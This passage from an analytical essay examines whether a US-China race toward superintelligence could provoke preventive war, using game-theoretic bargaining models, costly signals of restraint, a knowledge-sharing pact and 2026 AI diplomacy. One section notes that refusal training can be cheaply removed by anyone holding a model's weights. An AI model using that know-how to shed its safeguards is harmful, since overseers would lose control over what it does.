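A strike and a defence that would each be inadequate alone could together look tempting. But the target can respond by adding weapons, and if it had 200 instead of 100, the 10 per cent in the middle row would rise to 18 per cent. The attacker would also have to trust these percentages without having tested the plan on a real enemy. Fearon's argument is therefore more convincing about what a cautious leader would attempt than about what is physically possible.

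Whether an AI race meets these conditions also depends on how long an advantage would last. Fearon accepts that AI could weaken a deterrent until the defender adapted. He expects the delay to be manageable because the attacker would also need time to manufacture and test an invention and train its military to use it. This will be less reassuring to people who expect AI to run the factories too.

If the deterrent survives, the declining state has much less reason to attack. In the earlier example, state B attacked because a much stronger rival would leave it almost nothing. If B's nuclear weapons guaranteed it more than 22 per cent of the later benefits, B would wait.

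That guarantee covers only what a state would plausibly risk nuclear war to keep. This includes its own territory and government, but may not include a disputed island. Fearon accepts that AI could help a state take or hold such places, for example by improving China's ability to disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. For conventional war in general, he guesses that AI would favour the defender, because attackers have to cross open ground, where they are exposed to better sensors and weapons. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* also argues that the advantages of being first are probably smaller than they appear, because armies at war adapt to each other in ways that would deny easy victories even to a perfect intelligence.

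### The case for a large shift

Fearon's own 1995 theory gives strong grounds for expecting war if he is wrong about nuclear weapons. States keep many agreements because they would lose trade and allies by breaking them. A state with a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let it impose its will on all rivals and keep doing so, could ignore those losses.

The rivals would not necessarily object to the technology itself. If the leader could bind itself to share the new wealth and leave other countries alone, they would have every reason to prefer that to nuclear war. But they could not rely on a promise to do so, because this is the commitment problem in its most extreme form.

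The two sides can therefore agree about how bargaining fails and still disagree about whether it will fail in an AI race. In the example, whether it fails depends on what B could still refuse to give up after the shift. Fearon thinks a nuclear-armed B could refuse a great deal, but B could refuse almost nothing if AI had overcome its deterrent.

The answer may also differ between countries. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, focuses on a Chinese attempt to sabotage an American lead in superintelligence, but adds that Russia may have more reason to try, because China can compete in AI and Russia cannot. But Russia has a large nuclear arsenal and is developing new ways to deliver it, so by Fearon's reasoning it is also among the countries with the least to fear.

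### Whether anyone can see the shift coming

A state launches a preventive attack only if it expects a shift in power. The forecasts in the RAND collection, all written in 2025, vary widely. Miles Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 AI would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe thought AGI could emerge within five to ten years, Karl Mueller did not expect it before the 2030s, and Sarah Kreps put it 15 to 30 years away.

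These differences could decide whether a state attacks. In Bas and Coe's example, a state that already had a new technology attacked if its rival's chance of acquiring it was above about 11 per cent a year, which is the same as an even chance within six years. An even chance within 15 years is less than 5 per cent a year. Applied to a rival's programme, Brundage's forecast would therefore justify an attack and Kreps's would not. (The example also assumes a fairly cheap war, so it shows how much timing matters, not when a real government would attack.)

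*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes that experts now forecast earlier dates for AI outperforming people. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers' combined estimate was a 50% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047, and many experts now expect this within a decade. AI coding agents already play a crucial role in building AI. This may be an early stage of an intelligence explosion, in which each generation of AI helps create a better one more quickly.

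Kreps thinks the years before AGI are more dangerous than its arrival, because governments know that something important is coming but cannot tell how far along their rivals are or how those rivals would respond to pressure. Kreps compares this period with the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union had repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. AI progress could be harder to judge than nuclear forces, since it lies in data, code and private computing clusters instead of missiles that a satellite can count. Kreps therefore favours moving quickly, as long as governments can follow one another's progress through published tests and signs such as computing and energy use. Once AGI exists, it might also help leaders predict how a rival would interpret their actions.

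Kreps's proposal would reduce the danger from private information but could make the commitment problem worse. A fast race leaves the rising state less time for the gradual compensation that makes a slow shift safer in Powell's theory. With good information, a declining state would also know when its last chance to attack had come, which is what the attacker in Bas and Coe's model is waiting to learn. The proposal is therefore more useful when states would otherwise misjudge each other than when they correctly see that one of them is about to dominate.

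It also requires some openness, which fast races discourage. Kreps acknowledges that a state could put itself at a disadvantage by disclosing its progress to a secretive rival. Brundage objects to the speed itself, arguing that competition already leads companies to cut corners. In 2025, outside testers had a few days or weeks to examine a new model, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes held models back for many months.

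Uncertainty can also restrain states. Vaynman and Volpe assume that technological leads will be short and of uncertain size and duration, which gives a leader less reason to gamble on using one. Fearon similarly argues that if both sides suspect hackers have got into their military systems, neither can be confident that a complicated operation will work, which could mildly favor peace. *Triple Risk* argues that cyberattacks could instead make war more likely, because a state might enter a confrontation expecting to win, unaware that a rival had compromised its systems. Which effect is stronger depends on whether governments suspect the intrusions, which hackers will try to hide.

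### What leaders believe

Mueller argues that leaders' beliefs about what AI can do will matter more for stability than the rate of progress or the technology's real effects. Advocates of AGI have claimed that it could give a state irresistible offensive power, invulnerability to nuclear attack, explosive economic growth and the ability to manipulate an enemy's political system. A government that believed only that AGI would make its rival invulnerable to nuclear attack might attack, whether or not Fearon was right. Even a real shift in power might pass without a preventive war if no government believed these claims.

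*Triple Risk* suggests that most policymakers will probably dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they see it. That would make a preventive war less likely, but it would also make governments slower to guard against losing control of AI. Some American officials, however, already describe the stakes as enormous. In 2024 a congressional advisory commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, and in September 2026 President Trump said that whoever wins AI wins. Such statements are weak evidence of a motive for war, since a leader can think AI will decide economic leadership without expecting it to defeat a nuclear deterrent. A Chinese official could still interpret them as signs of a military ambition.

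Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, used Burdette and Demelash's study to describe a dilemma for people who want to warn governments about AI. Officials may fail to prepare if they do not understand how powerful AI could become, but if they do understand, they may see more reason to attack. The dilemma is sharpest if AI will be decisive. If Fearon is right, an accurate briefing would make officials less inclined to attack, because they would learn the technology's limits as well as its power.

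China's leaders may not see their country as the declining state. *Triple Risk* judges that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. Mueller suggests that Beijing might be content to let American companies get there first and then use the technology more effectively, in which case spying on those companies would make more sense than attacking them. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private laboratory.

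Expectations about the rival's intentions, the last variable in Burdette and Demelash's framework, could also change. Mueller points out that many forecasts combine dramatic technological change with the assumption that US-Chinese relations will stay as they are. On Mueller's timeline, both countries will probably have new leaders before AGI arrives. Those leaders could improve or worsen relations, so a government that attacked now would be guessing the intentions of people not yet in power.

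### Whether an attack would work

An attacker would have many possible targets, including laboratories, chip factories, data centres, power supplies, the models themselves and the people who build them. Mueller lists almost as many methods, including missile strikes, cyberattacks and assassination. This variety makes complete protection very expensive, because an attacker can choose whatever the defender has left exposed.

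But damaging a programme is much easier than stopping it. According to Mazarr, neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Mueller likewise thinks the size and diversity of the American AI industry make it hard to attack effectively. China's AI effort is more centrally controlled, which might make it easier to disrupt but would also help the government organise protection and repairs.

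The further behind the laggard is, the more an attack has to destroy. Suppose the leader is one year from finishing and the laggard is three years away. If progress is proportional to computing power, destroying half of the leader's computers would double its remaining time to two years, and the leader would still win. The laggard would have to destroy more than two thirds of them to finish first, and more still if the leader could rebuild. If the laggard were only three months behind, destroying a fifth would tie the race. An attack is therefore most likely to work in a close race, where the laggard has a reasonable chance of winning without it.

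The incentive to attack also depends on whether the lead is in methods or in computing power. Brundage expects that other states will not be far behind the United States in methods, partly because they can steal them, and that their main limitation will be a shortage of computing power. Vaynman and Volpe assume rough parity between the United States and China, citing the strong test results of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. These views are compatible, because a country can build a model that does well on tests and still lack the computers to run millions of copies of it. If the laggard mainly lacks computing power, stealing the leader's best model would not close the gap, so it would have more reason to attack data centres, which are the hardest targets to hit secretly.

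An attacker might also accept heavy losses. Rehman and colleagues suggested that a losing state might willingly trade its rook for its opponent's queen, and Mueller repeats the point to explain why a threat to retaliate only against the attacker's AI industry might not deter an attack. A state with little AI to lose would not mind much if both programmes were destroyed.

### Whether the costs are bearable

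The attacks that are least risky for a state are unlikely to stop a large AI programme. A small cyberattack endangers few of the attacker's people, and the victim may never prove who was responsible. A bombing campaign could do far more damage, but the victim would know immediately who did it.

Suppose stopping the leader would be worth 0.4 to the laggard. A covert cyberattack that costs 0.01 is then worth trying if its chance of success is above 2.5 per cent, while a missile campaign with an expected cost of 0.3 needs a chance above 75 per cent. Mueller similarly notes that a state has little reason not to make a low-cost attack, even if it will probably fail. These conditions favour repeated sabotage over war, as long as the cost of sabotage stays low.

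The next table combines the risk of nuclear escalation with Fearon's argument about what a declining state could still protect. The numbers for B are the same as before, including a cost of 0.1 for the attack itself and 10 for a nuclear war.

| Share of the later benefits B can protect | Highest risk of nuclear war at which B attacks |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 2.1% |
| 20% | 1.2% |
| 30% | 0.3% |

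B never attacks if it can protect a third of the later benefits, so nuclear weapons make a preventive attack less likely by limiting what B stands to lose. They also make fighting more dangerous. This second effect does not depend on the outcome of the debate about future AI, because the leader has nuclear weapons today, which is when B would have to attack.

According to *Triple Risk*, it is hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless, such as training a model in a data centre, but this can't be ruled out. In the Cuban missile crisis, the United States risked nuclear war to prevent a change in the balance of power. The paper suggests that a similar gamble would be most likely if a rival's AI were visibly going through an intelligence explosion, because the shift in power would be easier to believe in and there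 might be only weeks to act.

A war could also start over Taiwan, which produces a large share of the world's advanced chips. A government worried about losing the AI race might be less willing to back down in a crisis over Taiwan, even if it would not bomb a data centre. German leaders in 1914 wanted Russia to mobilise first so that Russia would appear to be the aggressor. A state with a preventive motive may likewise prefer to let an existing dispute escalate, which would make its motive hard to recognise even afterwards.

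The costs also help explain why Burdette and Demelash think a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. A state that already had AGI might use it to defend itself or to attack precisely, which would lower the cost of attacking and improve the odds of success. It would also know what the technology could do, while a state that was behind would have to rely on a forecast. But against a nuclear-armed rival, the state with AGI would face the same risk of retaliation unless AGI had solved the problems Fearon describes.

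### How states have acted before

Statistical evidence on whether arms races lead to war is mixed. Michael Wallace reported in 1979 that 23 of the 28 serious disputes between major powers that followed an arms race ended in war, compared with 3 of the 71 others. Critics objected that Wallace had counted each pair of states in the world wars as a separate case. Paul Diehl repeated the analysis in 1983 with different rules and found that only a quarter of the disputes that followed a mutual military build-up ended in war, and that most of the wars did not follow one.

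Even a strong correlation would not show that arms races cause wars, since states that expect a war have reason to arm for it. An AI race also differs from the races in these studies because companies build most of the AI, largely to make money. A rival can therefore infer less about a government's intentions from rapid growth in AI spending than from rapid growth in its army.

*When Are Power Shifts Dangerous?* (Lee) compared twelve shifts among great powers between 1860 and 1945 and found that the declining state's military strategy correctly predicted war or peace in a large majority of them. War was likely when the declining state had a manoeuvre strategy, which aims for a quick victory by outflanking or disrupting the enemy, and unlikely when it expected to wear its enemy down in a war of attrition.

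The finding rests on only twelve cases, all from before the nuclear standoff, but it agrees with the bargaining models, in which a quick victory means smaller losses and better odds. For AI, it suggests watching for a government that believes it can disable a rival's programme quickly and decisively. A plan to bomb hundreds of well-defended sites would look more like a war of attrition.

The closest precedent is the American nuclear advantage after 1945, which Bas and Coe used to show why an attacker might wait. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* compares that advantage to being the first to develop superintelligence. Several hawks, including senior military officers, argued for a preventive war, but the idea never got beyond a strategy exercise, and Eisenhower balked at the number of people it would kill. The United States could have attacked then with much less risk to its own cities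 than the United States or China would face if it attacked the other today.

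## Making restraint credible

The state leading an AI race could try to avert a preventive attack by promising not to use a decisive strategic advantage to threaten other states' survival. Patell and Guest's *Demonstrating Restraint* calls this strategy restraint and examines how the United States could make such a promise credible. Patell and Guest are not sure that AI could give any state so large an advantage, but fear of one could still lead a rival to attack.

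Patell and Guest argue that reassuring a rival can serve American interests, though it may look like an undeserved concession, because a war with a major power would be extremely damaging to the United States even if it won. Private companies build most American AI, but rivals may not distinguish them from the government. When Google DeepMind's AlphaGo surpassed human players at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated the company's abilities as part of American state power.

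### Tying the leader's hands

Patell and Guest adapt a model that Fearon published in 1997, in which a state tries to convince a challenger that it will fight. In their version, a leader tries to convince a rival that it will hold back when it could easily win.

State A is about to gain a decisive advantage over state B, and only A knows whether it is restrained or aggressive. A first sends a signal, such as a public pledge, and B then attacks or waits. If B waits, A gains its advantage and either dominates B or holds back. The table gives invented payoffs, before subtracting any loss from signaling.

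| Outcome | Restrained A | Aggressive A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| B attacks | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| B waits and A holds back | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B waits and A dominates B | 0 | 5 | −10 |

If B knew that A was aggressive, it would attack and lose 2 instead of 10. If it knew that A was restrained, it would wait.

A leader ties its hands when it accepts a penalty that applies only if it breaks its promise. Suppose A makes a public pledge, and breaking it would reduce A's payoff by 3 through lost reputation. An aggressive A would still gain 5 − 3 = 2 by dominating B, so it would break the pledge. It would also be willing to make the pledge, because doing so carries no immediate penalty and might prevent an attack. Since both types of leader would make the pledge, B can't use it to infer which type A is.

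With a penalty of 5 or more, even an aggressive A gains nothing by dominating B. Both types of A can make the pledge and keep it, so B can safely wait without knowing which type it faces. In general, the penalty must be at least as large as the gain from dominance. In terms of Powell's condition, the penalty reduces what the leader could secure by force, so the leader can credibly promise more.

A penalty can reveal A's type only in the special case where an aggressive leader also fears that B might catch up if it holds back. Suppose such a leader would lose 3 by holding back, and the penalty is 8. It would also lose 3 by dominating B and taking the penalty, so it would rather refuse the pledge and fight now, losing only 2. The refusal reveals A's type to B, but it leads to war.

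### Signals that an aggressive leader would copy

Patell and Guest compare tied hands with three other kinds of cost, using a classification by the political scientist Kai Quek:

- A state pays a sunk cost immediately, whatever it does later. Part of the cost of mobilising an army is of this kind.
- Instalment costs fall due later, again whatever the state does. Quek's example is the upkeep of a nuclear base in a country that the state has promised to defend.
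- A state pays a reducible cost at the start but can recover it by acting in a certain way. Quek's example is building bomb shelters, which repay some of their cost if war comes. A restrained leader could instead hand over a deposit and get it back by holding back.

The next table shows A's payoff when A gives up 6 to send a signal and B responds by waiting. Without a signal, B attacks and A gets −2.

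| Kind of cost | Restrained A | Aggressive A, if it holds back | Aggressive A, if it dominates B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk or instalment | −6 | −6 | −1 |
| Tied hands or reducible | 0 | 0 | −1 |

A restrained leader would pay a sunk cost of at most 2 to avoid a war, because the war would cost it 2. An aggressive leader would pay up to 7, which is the cost of the war plus the gain it expects from dominating B. A sunk cost of 6 therefore has the opposite of the intended effect, because only an aggressive leader would pay it. An aggressive leader would also pay any sunk cost that a restrained leader is willing to pay. Instalment costs fail for the same reason.

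In Fearon's original model, sunk costs can work because a state determined to fight gains more from convincing others than a bluffer does. When states signal restraint, however, the state with the worst intentions gains the most from convincing others.

Tied hands and reducible costs both work when the penalty for breaking a pledge exceeds the gain from dominance, but someone has to impose that penalty. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the United States benefited. Foreign governments might have little leverage over a dominant state. Patell and Guest think breaking the pledge would still damage the state's reputation, but probably not enough to outweigh the gain.

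They consider reducible costs more promising because a deposit doesn't depend on anyone's disapproval. In their model, though, the leader also loses the deposit if B attacks anyway. A leader that had deposited 6 would lose 8 in a war instead of 2, which could tempt B to demand further concessions.

### Growing gains and changing aims

A penalty large enough today may be too small once the leader has its advantage. If AI raised the gain from dominance from 5 to 20, a penalty of 6 would no longer stop an aggressive leader. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. A sum of money that seems enormous now might be trivial to a state whose economy AI had transformed. Patell and Guest suggest a deposit could grow with the economy, or consist of things that AI cannot make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts.

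The leader's aims may also change. A new government may take over, or the current one may become more ambitious as dominance comes within reach. Suppose B is sure that A is restrained today but thinks A will turn aggressive with probability p. B then loses 10p on average by waiting and 2 by attacking, so it waits only if p is at most 20 per cent. If A had a 5 per cent chance of turning aggressive each year, the cumulative probability would pass 20 per cent in the fifth year.

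Patell and Guest present a change in A's aims as a problem for tied hands too, but it appears less serious there under their own model. A penalty of 5 or more stops an aggressive leader as well as a restrained one, so it would still work if A changed from one to the other. The change matters when B is relying on A's good intentions, or when A's new ambitions are worth more to it than the penalty.

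### What the United States could do now

Patell and Guest propose several measures that would need no new technology. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents that define how an AI system should behave. The government could require audits and a public process before anyone removed those rules. It could also appoint officials with a record of restraint and tell more members of Congress about secret AI-based weapons programmes.

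Congress could demand a say before the president uses force, but the wording of the law would matter. The War Powers Consultation Act, a 2014 bill that never passed, would have covered combat operations that involve members of the armed forces and last more than a week. An attack by AI-controlled weapons might fall outside that definition, because it could involve no soldiers and end within days.

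Each measure would give a country only a little more to lose by breaking a promise. Patell and Guest hope that several together might be enough, particularly because a real rival, unlike the one in the game, would not know whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the United States will get one, or whether it would use one to threaten the rival's survival.

Suppose, in the same example, that B thinks A's gain from dominance is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10. A penalty of 2 then has a one-in-five chance of deterring A, because it works only if A would gain less than 2. B waits if the overall chance of being dominated is at most 20 per cent.

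| Chance that A gets a decisive advantage | Penalty needed to keep B from attacking |
|---|---|
| 100% | 8 |
| 50% | 6 |
| 25% | 2 |
| 20% or less | None |

Modest measures could therefore be enough for a rival that doubts the advantage will ever exist. They might need to last only a few years if the rival expects to catch up. B is also easier to reassure if war would be very destructive. If war cost B 8 instead of 2, B would wait even if it put the chance of being dominated at 80 per cent.

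Some measures could backfire by suggesting that powerful weapons are close. Suppose new rules on AI weapons raise the penalty from 2 to 3 but also raise B's estimate of the chance of a decisive advantage from 25 to 30 per cent. The chance of domination rises from 20 to 21 per cent, and B attacks. Patell and Guest accept this risk because they think such rules would be fairly weak evidence of a decisive advantage. But if leaders' beliefs about AI matter as much as Mueller argues, the wording and timing of an announcement could be as important as the rules.

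A rival might also fear many things that restraint does not rule out. A leader could let B survive and still use its power to take disputed territory or dictate terms of trade. If B would lose 3 by accepting those demands and 2 by fighting, it would rather fight, even if it were certain that the leader would let it survive. The game excludes this possibility because A either dominates B or leaves it with the full benefits of peace.

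### Deposits and automatic penalties

Patell and Guest also consider mechanisms that they describe as speculative and politically very unlikely today. In an escrow arrangement, the United States would give valuable assets to a third party and lose them if it broke its promise. An aggressive leader could wait until it had the assets back and then attack, which makes it difficult to decide when to return them. Patell and Guest suggest using AI chips as the assets, because the United States could keep them in another country indefinitely and operate them remotely. The host country could seize or destroy the chips if the United States broke its promise.

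A dominant state might also take its deposit back by force. If it had an even chance of succeeding, the deposit would have to be worth 10 instead of 5 to deter a leader that would gain 5 from dominance. The host could reduce this risk by destroying the assets as soon as it noticed an attack, so an aggressor would have to strike two targets at once.

A system could also automatically disable important assets, for example by cutting the power to military data centres, if it detects that the United States has struck first. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran contained a similar rule. If a party reported a serious violation, United Nations sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted.

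An automatic penalty can also punish an innocent state. If a restrained leader would lose 6 from a false alarm and 2 from a war, accepting the penalty to avoid war is worthwhile only if the chance of a false alarm is below one in three. A rival would also have a reason to fake evidence to trigger a false alarm.

### Removing the option to dominate

A leader that could not dominate its rivals would not need a penalty to deter it. Patell and Guest use the term "foreclosure guarantee" for a measure that removes the option of dominance. For example, the United States might build AI that lacked the abilities needed for dominance, or that refused to use them even when its operators asked. A reliable guarantee would solve both the power shift problem and the problem of changing aims, because neither greater gains nor greater ambition would give the leader the means to dominate.

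No one yet knows how to make AI refuse such requests reliably, and anyone with access to a model's internal parameters can cheaply undo its training to refuse. A rival would also need to know that the United States had no secret systems without the guarantee, which might require tracking large amounts of American computing power. Even harmless-looking AI could help scientists invent weapons that work without AI, or help build a successor that lacked the guarantee. Making each generation pass the guarantee on might prevent such successors, but would also make it harder for developers to correct a system whose goals turned out to be wrong.

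Weapons could have limits too. In the 1980s, the engineer Eric Drexler proposed "active shields", weapons that can be used only for defence. A weapon that fires only after an enemy attack has to detect who attacked first, and both sides would have reasons to deceive it. A missile that shuts down over a rival's territory only has to detect its own location, so this limit would be easier to build and agree on. But active shields would reassure a rival only if they made up most of the arsenal and the rival could check that no one had removed the limits.

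Frelinger and Mueller avoid the problem of trust by recommending that the United States make its AI industry more resilient, so that an attack would achieve less. This could deter an attacker without any promise of restraint, but a weaker rival would still have as much to fear from American success.

### A pact that the laggard can enforce

A promise is easier to believe if the other side can punish a breach. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) study a pact in which the laggard stops pursuing one kind of technology and the leader shares other knowledge in return. If the leader stops sharing, the laggard resumes the race. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use civilian nuclear technology and checks that they are not building weapons.

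In each period of the model, two states choose whether to pay for AI research. Research may produce a useful discovery, and it may also cause an accident that harms both states. Any discovery might be transformative AI, a breakthrough that brings lasting benefit to the winner and lasting harm to the loser. Nobody knows in advance how many discoveries it will take to get there.

Under the pact, only the leader does research. Each time it makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap between them stays the same and the leader will still reach the breakthrough first. The laggard gains knowledge without paying for research, and there are fewer accidents because only one state is experimenting. If either side cheats, both return to racing permanently.

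Whether this works depends on the size of the gap, measured in discoveries. Stafford and Trager give an example in which losing the race reduces a state's payoff by 4 in every later period and the research cost is 1.

| Gap | Leader | Laggard | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Willing to share | Prefers to race | Race |
| 2 | Willing to share | Willing to stop | Pact |
| 3 or more | Prefers not to share | Willing to stop | Race |

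The laggard will give up the race and the leader will keep sharing only if the gap between them is neither too small nor too large, which Stafford and Trager call the Goldilocks effect. A laggard only one discovery behind has too good a chance of winning to give up, and a leader three ahead doesn't fear a race enough to keep sharing. They find that the effect occurs when discoveries are frequent and moderately valuable, any one discovery is unlikely to be the breakthrough, and the stakes of the breakthrough are high.

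Higher stakes make this pact easier to sustain because they give the leader more reason to avoid a race. If the harm from losing were only 1 per period, the laggard would accept the pact at any gap, but the leader would never keep its side.

A large enough gap between the leader and the laggard always prevents a race, unless ordinary discoveries are so valuable that no gap can. A laggard that is far behind may give up. If it doesn't, the leader may keep sharing to avoid the accidents that the laggard's research would cause.

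### Why knowledge can work better than money

The leader could instead pay the laggard to stay out of the race. But the leader would keep all its discoveries, so the gap would grow and the laggard's threat to resume racing would weaken. Suppose the laggard would no longer bother to race once it was five discoveries behind. The leader would then stop paying. A laggard that was four behind would foresee this and start racing while it still had a chance. The leader would expect that and stop paying even earlier. Repeated for smaller and smaller gaps, the same reasoning can keep the deal from holding at all.

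Sharing knowledge avoids this because it keeps the laggard close enough to be a threat. Stafford and Trager also find cases where payments work but sharing does not. Payments can last if discoveries are so rare that the gap would grow slowly.

The pact can sometimes survive cheating that the other side cannot see. In one version of the model, the laggard can do research secretly, but an accident would expose it. The laggard may still prefer to comply if the breakthrough is far away or accidents are harmful enough. In another version, the laggard cannot see the leader's discoveries, so the leader shares something on a fixed schedule. A leader that has had bad luck and made no discoveries may have nothing to share, so it will look like it is cheating and the deal can collapse. Stafford and Trager test these problems separately, so they do not show that the pact would work if both sides could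 hide their research.

### What the pact leaves unsolved

Like the concessions that lower enmity in the two-team race, sharing means the laggard loses less by letting the leader win. But sharing stops once the leader has won, and the laggard can then no longer punish a broken promise. The model assigns the loser a fixed loss from that point on, so it does not solve the problem Patell and Guest address, which is how the winner will behave.

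The laggard also has no option to attack, and the example suggests that it might want one. In each period under the pact, the laggard has a 36 per cent chance of receiving a discovery worth 0.45 in every later period, and a 4 per cent chance of a defeat after which it loses 4 in every later period. These almost cancel out, but the laggard also suffers an average of 0.25 in damage from the leader's accidents, so it would be slightly better off if nobody did research. It would prefer an attack that permanently ended all research to the pact if its losses from attacking were less than about 2.4. Stafford and Trager suggest adding conflict and sabotage in future work.

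Their historical example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to stop nuclear weapons from spreading to other countries. Non-nuclear states objected to a permanent division between themselves and the nuclear powers, and some of them could have built a bomb within years. The superpowers then added promises of access to civilian nuclear technology, and the United Nations General Assembly approved the treaty in 1968.

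The political scientist Dane Swango argues that the treaty was not a bargain of this kind, because the United States had not committed to helping the states that signed. The evidence on the treaty's effects is mixed. Some studies find that civilian nuclear assistance makes countries more likely to seek weapons, but one of these studies also finds that joining the treaty makes countries less likely to start a weapons programme.

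Unlike in the model, the leaders already had the bomb when they made the treaty. Other states could still threaten to build their own, so the leaders had a reason to keep sharing. That is encouraging for AI if other states can still challenge the first one to make a breakthrough. If the breakthrough gives the leader a decisive advantage, the laggard can no longer make the threat that would keep the leader sharing.

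### What governments have done

In May 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that their governments should hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). In September, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed a system for the two countries to warn each other about AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, noted that the talks excluded US chip export controls.

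After a summit in Washington later that month, the two governments announced the dialogue and a communication channel for incidents. The White House called the subject "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. Berkowitz reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would have to disclose. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, public statements in mid-November still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

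Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent then said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Over a week later, neither government had explained how this would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

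In Patell and Guest's model, none of these steps would count as a significant costly signal. Meetings and a hotline cost little, and neither government has handed over anything it would lose by breaking its word. Breaking a public pledge might damage a leader's reputation, but a pledge this vague is hard to break visibly. An aggressive leader could also dominate a rival with weapons that remain under human control. Such a leader would therefore be as willing as a restrained one to agree to all of these steps.

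The channel could still help a government whose AI had accidentally caused damage abroad to explain what had happened before the other side mistook it for an attack. But a government that had ordered an attack could also call it an accident, so the explanation would be more convincing if it came with technical records that the other side could check. Patell and Guest also value regular diplomacy as a way to notice changes in a rival's aims and to negotiate stronger commitments. EconoTimes reported in *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* that Bessent said the talks would cover how to assess advanced models before release. If each country eventually let the other check its assessments, it would give up some secrecy, which is a greater sacrifice than attending a meeting.

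A deal on chips would be closer to Stafford and Trager's pact, but the United States tightened its limits on exports of advanced AI chips to China just before the Shenzhen summit, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). It could instead ease those limits in return for a Chinese commitment to give up a particularly dangerous line of AI research. The United States would have to release the chips in stages, because it could stop later shipments if China cheated but could not take back chips it had already delivered. China could resume the research if the shipments stopped.
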